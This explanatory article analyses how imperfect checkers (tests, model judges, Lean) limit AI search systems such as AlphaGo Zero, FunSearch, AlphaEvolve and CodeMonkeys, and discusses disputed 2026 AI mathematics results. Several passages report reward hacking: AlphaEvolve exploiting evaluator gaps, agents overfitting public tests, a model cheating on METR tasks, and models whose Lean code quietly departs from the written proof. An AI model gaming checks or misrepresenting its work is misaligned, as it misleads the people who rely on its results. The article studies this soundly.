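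A model with unlimited attempts will eventually write a program that passes the tests, if it can write one at all. Its final accuracy is then the share of its passing programs that are correct. For several weaker models, this share was lower than the single-attempt accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o, so with these tests, no number of extra attempts would let them match it.

The errors the tests missed were often mundane. One task asked for a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. The original tests used only whole numbers, so they passed a program that wrongly converted decimals to whole numbers.

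Stroebl and colleagues then scored the results, giving one point for a correct program, zero for finding no passing program, and a penalty of zero to eight points for a wrong program that passed. With a four-point penalty, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models they plotted, even if computing cost nothing. When the penalty was high enough, the best number of attempts was zero.

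Extra attempts do harm here because they go mostly to hard tasks, where the hit rate is low and a program that passes is more likely to be wrong. The accepted-answer formula also gives the break-even point. If an accepted error does c times as much harm as a correct answer does good, an attempt is worth making only when the odds of a correct candidate exceed c·F/T. With c = 4 and the checker from the start of this section, the hit rate must be above about 0.4%.

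These results have several limits:

- The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the tasks are short functions.
- The best number of attempts varied a lot. For the Code Llama and Command models it was much higher when errors cost little, and the researchers could not explain why.
- People wrote the tests in advance. A user with a new task would often rely on tests written by a model, which may also reject correct programs.
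- Much of the effect came from tasks with poor tests, so better tests would raise the ceiling.

Poor tests are common, however, and they also affect well-known benchmarks of professional software work.

A strong model's wrong programs pass the tests more often than a weak model's. Iyengar reanalysed the HumanEval programs and found that F, the share of wrong programs that pass, rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a small early model, to 31% for GPT-4o. Across 17 models, the ranking by F matched the ranking by ability almost perfectly.

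Both findings can hold because a strong model writes far fewer wrong programs, even though the ones it does write are harder to catch. Suppose, for illustration, that the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 85%. With those values of F and T = 1, about 12% of the weak model's passing programs are wrong, compared with 5% of the strong model's.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, found the same pattern when language models act as checkers. They had 15 models judge one another's answers to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. One of the stronger checkers, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the more capable Qwen3-32B. F therefore rose from 32% to 83%. Even if a checker accepts every correct answer, an F of 83% means that its approval multiplies the odds that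 an answer is correct by only 1.2.

The reason seems to be the kind of mistake the models make. Weak models contradict themselves or make visible slips, while strong models tend to make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it.

Harder problems had a different effect on these checkers, lowering T with no clear trend in F. The checkers often solved the problem themselves and compared the results, so they rejected correct answers when their own solution was wrong. Zhou and colleagues found such a mistake in 39.1% of the wrongful rejections on hard problems. Hard problems therefore worsen the result of the accepted-answer formula in two ways, by lowering both the hit rate and T.

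Weak generators gained the most from checking in this study because their errors were easy to spot. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, checking by GPT-4o cut Gemma2-9B's gap behind the larger Gemma2-27B from 10.3 points to 2.5, so a good checker can make up for a moderate difference between generators. But on the hardest problems, and with strong generators, GPT-4o improved the results little more than a checker with seven billion parameters did.

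Part of the problem is that users keep the same threshold when they change generators. Iyengar studied 19 reward models, which are trained to score answers. For 16 of them, wrong answers from a larger Llama model passed a fixed threshold more often than wrong answers from a smaller one. When the threshold was reset so that each generator's correct answers passed equally often, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often for only nine reward models, which is what chance would produce. This correction isn't available for a pass-or-fail test, which has no threshold to reset. Adding judges may not solve the problem either, since a third of the wrong answers on one set of mathematics problems were accepted by at least six of eight judges.

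A checker's error rates depend on the generator as well as the checker. A test suite that was good enough for last year's model may be too lax for this year's, even if the tests haven't changed.

### When more search makes the answer worse

With more search on a single problem, accuracy can stop rising. It can even fall if the checker has a flaw that gives some wrong answers higher scores than any correct one.

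Suppose that 1% of candidates are correct and one in 10,000 is an exploit, a wrong answer that the checker scores above every correct one. All other wrong answers score below the correct ones. With best-of-100, an exploit rarely turns up, and the system returns a correct answer 63% of the time. Its success rate peaks at about 95% with 460 candidates. The rate falls to 37% with 10,000 candidates, because the search has usually found an exploit, and to below 1% with 50,000. The coverage formula applies to exploits as well as to correct answers, so a large enough search will find both.

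Researchers call this over-optimisation of a proxy score. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied it in language models in 2022. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* reports their finding that optimising against a fixed, learned score kept raising that score, while real quality peaked and then fell. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it.

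Dorner and colleagues found that when answers are simply right or wrong, best-of-N can get worse with more candidates only if the checker's ROC curve is not concave. A non-concave curve means that somewhere on the scale a higher score goes with a lower chance of being right. If scores are merely noisy, adding candidates brings smaller and smaller gains but does no harm.

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* makes a similar distinction for graded quality. If score and quality follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, choosing the highest-scored of N candidates gains ρ times as much as choosing with a perfect score, so a correlation of 0.5 halves the gain at every N. For large N, matching a perfect checker choosing from N candidates takes about N^(1/ρ²) candidates, or N^4 when ρ is 0.5. Gains slow as N grows but never reverse. This statistical model is a poor guide to real judges. A language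 model whose scores had a correlation of about 0.12 with real quality still delivered 74% of a perfect checker's results with 32 candidates, because it ranked the best ones well.

The same paper reproduced the decline in a small experiment where every answer could be checked exactly. The task was to find a hidden program of four simple arithmetic operations. One checker ran each candidate and counted how many of eight examples it got right. The other was a statistical formula, fitted to 1,000 examples per task, that predicted the result based on which operations the program contained. Programs chosen by the exact checker got 8% of the examples right with one candidate and 83% with 2,048. Those chosen by the formula improved until about 512 candidates and then fell to 10%, while their predicted scores kept rising.

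In a larger version with about ten billion possible programs, performance plateaued instead of collapsing. At 4,096 candidates, the learned checker achieved about a third of what the exact one did. So the harm from a large search depends on the task and on how exploitable the checker is. These are toy problems in a preprint, and they are better evidence for the mechanism than for its size in practice.

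A checker can misjudge work even when the generator isn't trying to deceive it. In *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, picking the programs that a language-model judge scored highest from ordinary, honest attempts was enough to produce large gaps between judged and real quality. When a model wrote programs intended to win over the judge, the judge's scores did not rise.

The damage was greater in training. When a model was trained on a learned score that was never updated, the score rose while the model's real performance fell by 90%. Regularly updating the score with real test results for a tenth of the answers kept performance six times as high. An exact check that takes a lot of resources can therefore still be useful when it covers only a sample of answers, as long as its results keep correcting the learned score.

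### Errors in a long chain

In a chain of steps, a wrongly accepted step can spoil everything that follows. The earlier calculation for a 100-step task assumed an ideal checker. With an imperfect checker, the accepted-answer formula gives the probability that each accepted step is right, and all 100 must be right. The figures below assume that the checker never rejects a correct step.

| False-accept rate F | Whole chain right, generator at 90% per step | Whole chain right, generator at 10% per step |
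|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 41% |
| 1% | 89% | 1 in 5,500 |
| 10% | 33% | About 1 in 10^28 |

Even a poor checker greatly helps the 90% generator. With a checker whose F is 10%, that generator gets the whole chain right one time in three, which it would almost never do unaided. The same checker is useless for the 10% generator. Step-by-step checking can make up for very weak parts only if the checker is close to perfect.

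Longer tasks also need better checkers. The expected number of wrongly accepted steps grows in proportion to the task's length, so F has to shrink by the same factor. A 1,000-step task with 90% accuracy per step needs an F of about 0.01% to succeed 99% of the time.

Wrongful rejections do little harm in this calculation, because the generator tries the step again. They matter more when a search keeps a few partial solutions and drops the rest for good. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, tested this kind of search with two models of seven billion parameters. After each step, a learned checker ranked the partial solutions, and the search continued only from those ranked highest. They compared it with unguided sampling that produced the same number of complete solutions, and counted a problem as solved if at least one of them was correct.

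Guided search beat unguided sampling when each produced few solutions, but fell behind as the number grew. On GSM8K, with a checker that judged each step, guided search led by more than 20 points with one solution. It had fallen behind by the time each method produced 16, and at 32 it trailed by about 5 points. On the harder MATH problems, with a checker that predicted whether a partial solution would end in a right answer, unguided sampling overtook guided search at four solutions and led by about 20 points at 32.

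Yu and colleagues traced most of the failures to the checker. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches with the second kind of checker, the generator had produced a partial solution that could still have led to the right answer, but at some stage the checker ranked all such solutions too low to keep. The problem grew with difficulty. For one of the models, guided search with 32 solutions trailed by 3 points on the easiest MATH problems and by 24 on the hardest. When the training data left out the hardest problems, the gap on them was 33 points.

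The comparison is somewhat unfair to guided search because it counts a problem as solved if any of the 32 solutions is right, and a user would still need a checker to find that solution. Even so, it shows how checking each step can backfire, since one bad ranking removes a whole family of solutions, while unguided sampling starts over for each solution.

Relying less on the checker's ranking helped in preliminary tests by Yu and colleagues. Another remedy is backtracking, where the search can return to an earlier step and take a different branch. Their search did not allow this. They note that methods such as Monte Carlo tree search do, but require more computing.

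Backtracking can work even with a poor checker. Suppose the 90% generator is paired with a checker whose F is 10%, and no continuation can be right after a wrong step. The checker then accepts 91% of proposed next steps while the chain is correct, but only 10% after a wrong step. The probability of three rejections in a row is therefore 73% after a wrong step and 0.07% after a correct one. A system that backs up after three rejections will catch many of its errors soon after making them, and a false alarm will make it repeat only a little work.

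This depends on the checker's mistakes being independent from one step to the next. If a strong generator makes one subtle mistake and reasons consistently from it, as Zhou and colleagues observed, the later steps may look fine to a checker that missed the original mistake. The checker then doesn't reject those steps, so the system doesn't backtrack, and only a different kind of test, such as running the finished program, can expose the error.

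## What have games, algorithm design and software shown?

When a game of Go ends, a computer can instantly apply the rules to determine who has won. Algorithms are almost as easy to check, because a computer can run a proposed program and measure its output or speed, although somebody has to choose what to measure. Software engineers rely on tests, which cover only part of what a program should do. AI's achievements in the three fields follow the same order as the quality of the checks. AI systems are clearly superhuman at Go and have set records on selected problems in algorithm design, but in software the tests are too unreliable to show how good the systems are.

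### Games

AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned Go without any human games to copy. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe its training as a loop:

1. A neural network proposes moves. It takes the position on the board and returns a probability for each move, together with an estimate of who will win.
2. A tree search improves on the proposal. It explores 1,600 possible continuations, and the program then picks its move according to how often the search tried each one.
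3. The result retrains the network. The rules settle who won the game, and the training procedure brings the network's probabilities closer to the search's choices and its estimates closer to the actual results. The new network guides the next round of games.

At each position, the search follows the move with the highest value of Q + U. Q is the average of the network's estimates for the positions the search has reached through that move. U is a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the probability the network gave the move and N is the number of times the search has tried it. The bonus favours moves the network rates highly, but it shrinks with every try, so the search soon stops choosing a move that keeps leading to bad positions.

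Like Deep Blue, AlphaGo Zero needs an approximate checker for unfinished games, and it uses its network's estimate. People had tuned Deep Blue's score by hand, but AlphaGo Zero's training kept correcting its estimate against the results of finished games.

AlphaGo Zero began training with random play. In three days its first version played 4.9 million games against itself, running 1,600 simulations for each move. If an average game lasts 200 moves, that comes to about 1.6 trillion simulated continuations, which is only possible with a checker that takes almost no compute to run. This version then won all 100 games against the AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol.

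Silver and colleagues trained a larger version for 40 days and rated it on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games.

| Player | Elo rating | Result against people or programs |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero's network, without search | 3,055 | |
| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 | Beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 | Beat Lee Sedol in 2016 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 | Beat top professionals 60–0 online in 2017 |
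| AlphaGo Zero, with search | 5,185 | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 |

Search added 2,130 Elo points to the same network. Taken literally, that gap means the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the network with search, though the scale is hardly reliable across so large a gap. The comparison also understates what search contributed. The network had trained for 40 days to imitate the moves that search selected, so much of its strength without search also came from search.

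Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. It predicted them better than the self-taught network, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours of training. Checking results allows a system to improve beyond the examples people can give it.

AlphaZero applied the same loop to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) trained a separate network for each game, using no knowledge of the game beyond its rules. In chess, AlphaZero overtook the leading program, Stockfish, after four hours of training on more than 5,000 specialised processors. Once fully trained, it played 100 games against Stockfish, winning 28 and drawing 72. It examined about 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's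 70 million. These figures show how far a good generator can narrow a search, although they don't compare total computing because the two programs ran on different hardware.

### Algorithm design

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes FunSearch, which uses a language model as its generator. FunSearch is built for problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to score. A person writes an evaluator, which computes the score, and a skeleton, a program complete except for one crucial function.

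FunSearch takes two high-scoring versions of that function from a database and puts them in a prompt, and the language model writes another version. The evaluator runs the new program. FunSearch discards the program if it fails or produces invalid output, and otherwise stores it with its score for use in later prompts. The database has several separate populations. Every four hours FunSearch deletes the worse half of them and restarts each from a good program in one of the survivors, so that it doesn't keep searching in populations that have stopped improving.

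The cap set problem is to choose as many points in a grid as possible without any three lying on a line, where lines may wrap around the edges. In eight dimensions, with three positions along each, the grid has 6,561 points. The largest previously known set had 496 points, and FunSearch found one with 512. Checking it is easy because any two points determine the third point on their line. A computer only has to go through the 130,816 pairs and check that the third point is never in the set.

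Only four of 140 runs found the larger set, so a typical run looks like a failure. At that rate, about 100 runs give a 95% chance of finding it at least once. The coverage formula therefore applies to whole runs as well as to single candidates.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025, uses a similar loop with stronger models. In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report that the system can revise whole files with hundreds of lines, whereas FunSearch changed 10 to 20 lines. The models propose edits to an existing program, and the evaluator scores the edited version. The user can also order the tests by difficulty, so that only programs that do well on the easy ones go on to the harder ones.

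AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers. The usual method takes 64 multiplications of single numbers, and one based on Volker Strassen's 1969 work takes 49. AlphaEvolve's takes 48. If you apply it repeatedly to the blocks of a large n×n matrix, the number of multiplications grows as about n^2.792, compared with n^2.807 for the Strassen-based method. Mathematicians already had methods with even slower growth, so the result is a record only for 4×4 matrices.

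The check is exact here too. A computer multiplies out the formula and compares 4,096 coefficients with the correct ones. Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* sets 47 multiplications as an open problem, but warns that someone might solve it with more computing power alone and gain no mathematical insight. The check would still confirm the record, because it tests only whether the formula is correct.

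Better models also made slower checks practical. FunSearch needed millions of samples, so each evaluation had to finish within about 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands, and Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to use about 100 hours of computing on each. A million checks of 20 minutes take about 333,000 hours, and 3,000 checks of 100 hours take 300,000. The better generator therefore allows each check to use 300 times as much computing for roughly the same total.

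A follow-up, *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025), tested AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It slightly improved on the best known result for 23 of them, matched it for 36 and fell short on the rest, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). Gómez-Serrano told the magazine that an expert might have reached any one of these results in a few months, while his team, who were not experts in many of the fields, took a day or two per problem. These results show superhuman speed and breadth more than superhuman depth. The paper says AlphaEvolve is probably the wrong tool for problems that need deep new ideas.

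The choice of score greatly affected the search's results. One problem asks for an arrangement of cylinders in which every pair touches. Counting the touching pairs gives the search little guidance, because two cylinders that almost touch count the same as two that are far apart. Georgiev and colleagues got better results faster with a score based on the distances between the cylinders.

They also ran into what they call a "cheating phenomenon". Some conditions, such as a function never being negative, have to hold everywhere, but a program can test them only at a limited number of points. AlphaEvolve sometimes found candidates that exploited this gap. Other candidates exploited errors by cheap language models in the set-up. Both are real examples of the exploits described earlier. The mathematics was exact, but the evaluator tested only an approximation of it.

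An evaluator can also be too narrow. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) studied 121 runs of four systems that work like AlphaEvolve. On the competitive programming problems, the systems could see their scores on public tests, but the contest's organisers used private tests for the final judgement. When the researchers rescored the programs on the private tests, two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of their problems, meaning their public gains did not carry over. On one problem, one system gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while another lost 1,610 even though its public score had risen.

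### Software

A new software fault usually comes without a test, so Ehrlich, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *CodeMonkeys*, built a system that writes its own tests. They tried it on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 real faults, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have long since surpassed. The model writes a test that should reproduce the fault, then a fix, and revises both after running them. The system does this ten times for each fault, runs the ten fixes against the model-written tests, and keeps the three that pass the most. The model then writes further tests to choose between these three.

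At least one of the ten fixes was right for 69.8% of the faults. Choosing a fix at random solved 45.8% of them, and the full selection procedure solved 57.4%. The procedure therefore gained about 12 points over random choice, about half of the 24 points a perfect checker would have gained.

These percentages are accurate only if the benchmark's tests are right. Human reviewers chose the problems in SWE-bench Verified partly because the tests seemed to accept correct solutions. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and found flawed tests in at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark). The share may well be lower among the problems OpenAI did not audit, since models usually solve those.

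These flawed tests reject correct work, which lowers the true-accept rate T and makes good systems look worse than they are. They can also reward memorization. OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and a model that remembers the original fix can pass a test that rejects other correct fixes.

SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, has similar problems. In July 2026 OpenAI estimated that about 30% of its tasks are broken. If the broken tasks reject every correct solution, a perfect programmer would score only about 70%, and a higher score would be suspicious.

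Even a sound test does not show whether a fix is good enough to use. A software project's maintainers also want the new code to be readable, follow the project's conventions and be easy to change later. Tests of this kind measure none of these qualities, so a maintainer could still refuse to merge a patch that passes them all.

Cheating also makes results harder to verify. METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, reports a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 it estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the attempts in which the model cheated. METR does not consider these figures robust. Checking the final result can't establish whether the model cheated, so somebody has to examine the attempt itself,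 which takes far more effort than running a test.

### Does the composite or the model deserve the credit?

Changing one part of a system and keeping the rest can show how much that part matters. Removing the search from AlphaGo Zero lowers its rating by 2,130 points. Romera-Paredes and colleagues chose a fast language model over a better, slower one, and found that the choice of model made little difference to their results as long as it had been trained on enough code. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system that equals or beats AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks and performs well with openly available models. The AlphaEvolve figures come from another laboratory, so the budgets may differ, but some of AlphaEvolve's success evidently doesn't depend on Google's models.

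Other comparisons favour a stronger model. Georgiev and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve with a cheap language model and with one that cost 15 to 30 times as much. On a fairly simple problem, the cheap model needed about twice as many calls but still cost much less overall, and it beat the published record for a few dollars. On a harder problem, it never found the most elaborate constructions. The advantage of a better model is clearer in software, where OpenAI's o3 had a reported score of 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified. CodeMonkeys, which used a weaker model, would have reached 69.8% even with a perfect choice among its ten fixes.

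A strong general model can also work with a slow checker. Quanta Magazine describes how the mathematician Ernest Ryu used ChatGPT to prove that an optimisation method from 1983 always converges. Most of its attempts were wrong but contained useful steps. Ryu checked each attempt himself, which no one could do for a million FunSearch programs. He kept the correct parts and put them into the next prompt. He had a proof of a simplified version after about 12 hours of work, and the full proof a few days later.

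Standard numerical optimisation can produce some of the gains credited to language models and evolutionary search. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of runs on mathematical problems and used a standard optimisation method to adjust their numerical settings, with only 24 evaluations each. For 13 of 15 programs, this matched or beat the best score of the full run. Much of what the language models did was tune numbers, which older methods do well. Edits that changed a program's structure were more likely to raise the score, but they were less common.

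It makes no sense to divide the credit exactly between generator and checker, since either would achieve almost nothing without the other. The comparisons can show which improvement helps most at a given time. For AlphaGo Zero and FunSearch, it was search with a reliable checker. As models improve, they need fewer candidates and more of the gain comes from the model, though much of the model's ability may itself come from automatic checks during training.

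People also did more than the word "autonomous" suggests. FunSearch raised the best known lower bound on the growth rate of cap sets from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers then read its program, noticed a symmetry and restricted the search to symmetric solutions. This raised the bound to 2.2202, which was most of the total improvement.

A hint can have a similar effect. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for small sets of points with a certain geometric property, and it got stuck at sizes well above the smallest known. When they told it what size was possible, but not how to reach it, it found sets of that size. They also report that AlphaEvolve always did much better when the user was an expert on the problem. On average, setting up a problem took them a few hours at most. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding the constraints and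 scores that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

Sometimes the valuable part of a result is something the evaluator did not measure. Quanta Magazine reports that a group of mathematicians asked AlphaEvolve to maximise a quantity related to ways of shuffling a set of items. One of them noticed that the winning program became very short when the number of items was a power of two. The group studied the program and found high-dimensional cubes, which the score did not reward, in a structure that mathematicians had worked with for decades.

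The table shows how the work was divided in each system.

| System | Generator | Checker | Search | What humans supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Network trained from a random start | Rules for finished games, the network's own estimate for other positions | Tree search, 1,600 continuations per move in training | Rules, network design and learning method |
| AlphaZero | A separate network for each game | The same, with the rules of chess, shogi or Go | Tree search, about 80,000 positions per second in chess | Rules of each game, network design and learning method |
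| FunSearch | Codey, a language model for code | Program that runs each candidate and scores the output | Evolution in separate populations, about a million samples | Problem, evaluator, skeleton, and the symmetry that narrowed the search |
| AlphaEvolve | Gemini 2.0 Flash and Pro | User's evaluator, taking from seconds to about 100 hours of computing | Evolution of whole programs, thousands of samples | Problem, evaluator, starting program, expert hints and interpretation |
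| CodeMonkeys | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Tests written by the model, then the model's own choice | Ten attempts per fault, each revised over several rounds | Fault report, existing code, workflow, and the benchmark's tests for the final score |

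## What does a proof checker settle in mathematics?

Lean, a proof-checking language, almost never accepts an invalid proof. But a Lean check settles only one narrow question, and several disputes in 2026 were about related questions it does not settle.

### How Lean checks a proof

A person or a model first writes a formal statement of the theorem and then a proof of it. Most authors write the proof as a series of tactics, which are commands such as "use induction on n" or "simplify both sides". Lean turns these into a proof term, which records every inference, including those a textbook would leave to the reader. A small program called the kernel then checks each inference against the rules of Lean's logic and rejects the proof if any inference breaks them.

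Users have to trust very little of this machinery. Tactics can be complicated programs with bugs, and a language model may have written the proof by trial and error, but the kernel still rejects a bad step. The kernel is only several thousand lines long, and programmers have written independent versions that can recheck the same proofs. Lean lets an author leave a gap with the word "sorry" or assume an extra axiom, so a reader should confirm that the finished proof does neither.

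For a given formal statement, the false-accept rate F is close to zero. The kernel accepts every complete formal proof, but the true-accept rate T is lower for written proofs, because someone has to translate them into Lean first, and that can fail even when the proof is right. A failed attempt at formalisation is therefore only weak evidence against a proof.

The kernel also cannot check whether a formal statement matches what the author meant. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives an example that amounts to the following. A text defines n as the smallest natural number that is not the sum of two natural numbers, where zero counts as natural. No such number exists, because every n equals n + 0. The text then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and claims that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. Lean's function for the smallest member of a set returns 0 when the set is empty,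 so n becomes 0 and r becomes 1. Lean therefore accepts a valid formal proof of the claim, even though the n defined in the text does not exist.

A theorem that arrives with a Lean proof therefore raises four separate questions:

1. Is the formal proof valid? The kernel settles this, and anyone can run it again at little cost.
2. Does the formal statement mean what people intended? An expert has to read the statement and the definitions behind it.
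3. Does the written argument match the formal one? Somebody has to compare the two in detail.
4. Is the result worth having? Mathematicians find out by trying to understand and use it, which can take years.

Only validity is cheap to check.

### AlphaProof and what overtook it

AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind announced in 2024, applied AlphaZero's training loop to Lean. A language model proposed tactics, Lean ran each one and returned what remained to be proved, and a tree search decided which branches to pursue. Every proof or disproof that Lean accepted became training data. Another model had produced the practice problems by translating ordinary mathematics into millions of formal statements. Mistranslations did little harm, because any statement the system could prove or disprove was good practice, even if it didn't match the original.

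AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, a system for geometry, together scored 28 out of 42 at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Marcus (2025), in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*, notes that this was the highest possible silver-medal score. At the time, using a formal checker looked like the way to make progress. *Formal Mathematical Reasoning* (2024) observed that models working in ordinary language had mostly not got past the level of the AIME, an American school competition.

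That changed in 2025, when systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025), OpenAI's system was a general-purpose language model that wrote its proofs in ordinary prose without tools, and former medallists graded them. By August 2026, OpenAI was reporting progress on long-standing research problems, in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. AlphaProof needed Lean at every step of its search, but the models that overtook it could find a proof without Lean, so Lean's main use became checking the finished argument.

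### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can develop a singularity, where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth $1 million.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how its models found an answer. The company began on 1 September, after hearing rumours that others had solved two of the seven Millennium problems. It had some groups of AI agents work on the versions of the problem that say flows stay smooth, and others on the versions that say they don't. Nearly 100 agents soon solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, and OpenAI then moved more agents to Navier–Stokes. On 5 September, 88 hours after the start,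 a group of about 10,000 agents had a disproof. In their example, a smooth outside force drives a fluid, initially at rest, into an ever narrower and faster vortex.

GPT-6 Astra, a weaker model than the one that found the proof, then took another 17 hours to write it in Lean and verify it. OpenAI published the written proof and the Lean code on 8 September. It reported that solving the problem had used about 130 billion output tokens (the units of text a model produces) but gave no price for the formalisation. Executives put the cost of the solution in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) estimated it at $6–10 million, based on OpenAI's public prices.

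Few mathematicians doubted the result, mainly because the Lean code compiled. But they had trouble learning anything from the 166-page written proof. James Maynard of Oxford told NPR that it was very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano, who had worked on the AlphaEvolve experiments, complained that the paper does not explain which parts are important and which are routine. He thought it could help the field after serious rewriting.

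Maynard was one of 25 winners of the Fields Medal, a leading prize in mathematics, who signed a statement about AI that September. Bastounis and colleagues quote the statement, which describes solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. On this view, a proved theorem is a proxy score for understanding. When people prove a theorem, they usually understand the subject, because they have to in order to find a proof. A system that searches directly for a proof that Lean will accept can prove the theorem without that understanding.

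### When the Lean proof is a different proof

In October, Bastounis and colleagues compared parts of the written Navier–Stokes proof with the Lean code and found that they did not match. They argue that the Lean check provides no evidence that the written proof is right, though they do not claim that it is wrong.

One mismatch concerns equation (8.19), which bounds the solution of a simpler differential equation in terms of a given function F. To control m derivatives of the solution, the written proof uses m + 4 derivatives of F, but the closest Lean theorem uses m + 5. Both proofs split F into waves of different frequencies k and add up their contributions, which shrink like 1/(1 + |k|)³ in the written proof and 1/(1 + |k|)⁴ in the Lean proof. The faster decay requires the extra derivative. Both sums are finite, because in two dimensions any power above two is enough. The lemma verified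 in Lean is weaker than the one in the paper, but it was enough to prove the final theorem.

The other mismatch, at equation (10.19), is in both the method and the bound. Both proofs must bound a term containing the fluid's pressure. The written proof cites a known theorem about Riesz transforms, a family of operations on functions. The Lean proof instead uses derivatives of the velocity, so its bound contains a quantity that the paper's bound does not.

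Bastounis and colleagues trace such differences to the way models formalise proofs. Given a formal statement and a written argument, the model revises its Lean code until the kernel accepts it. Nothing in this loop tests whether the code still follows the written argument. To show this, they gave ChatGPT a wrong proof of the true statement that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. Asked to put this proof into Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and the kernel accepted the result.

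The same check can therefore have very different error rates for different questions. Lean's F is close to zero for the formal theorem, but it may be high for the written argument. The rate for the written argument probably also rises as models improve, because a strong model that tries to formalise a wrong argument repairs it and succeeds, whereas a weak model gets stuck, which reveals a problem.

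The mismatch is unlikely to threaten the theorem. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen believes the Lean code reflects a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, though a different one from the paper's. OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. If so, readers who want to understand the proof Lean verified will have to work it out from the code.

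Bastounis and colleagues also claim, more generally, that no AI system can always determine whether a mathematical text is well defined and therefore translatable, even if it could solve the halting problem (deciding whether any given program will eventually stop). Because this result concerns all possible texts, it rules out a perfect translator but not one that does well on the mathematics people actually write. There is no reason to think that human translators are exempt from this limit. The two mismatches are stronger evidence of a practical problem than the theorem is.

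### Results with and without a formal check

OpenAI announced several more results in October 2026, only some of them with Lean proofs. The table gives their status in early December, as far as public reports show.

| Claim | Lean proof | Outside assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 722 manuscripts (6 October) | For fewer than half of the main results | Piecemeal, with no overall verdict |
| Kakeya conjecture (26 October) | None reported | No verdict reported |
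| Exponential Time Hypothesis is false (26 October) | Yes | Review organised, no verdict reported |
| Yang–Mills theory exists (26 October) | Yes | Committee satisfied, but critics dispute what the proof achieves |

OpenAI's 722 AI-generated manuscripts cover 372 families of related results. They came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 problems, and each result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing on average, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. A day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a formalisation. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, citing the site Retraction Watch,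 reports that a company representative said about half of the results were published without full verification.

The 372 families amount to about 9% of the problems. Suppose the model had solved that share correctly, and a reviewer without Lean passed every correct proof and 5% of the wrong ones. By the formula for the accuracy of accepted answers, about a third of the proofs that passed would be wrong, while Lean would let through almost no wrong ones. OpenAI's real error rates are unknown and may be much lower.

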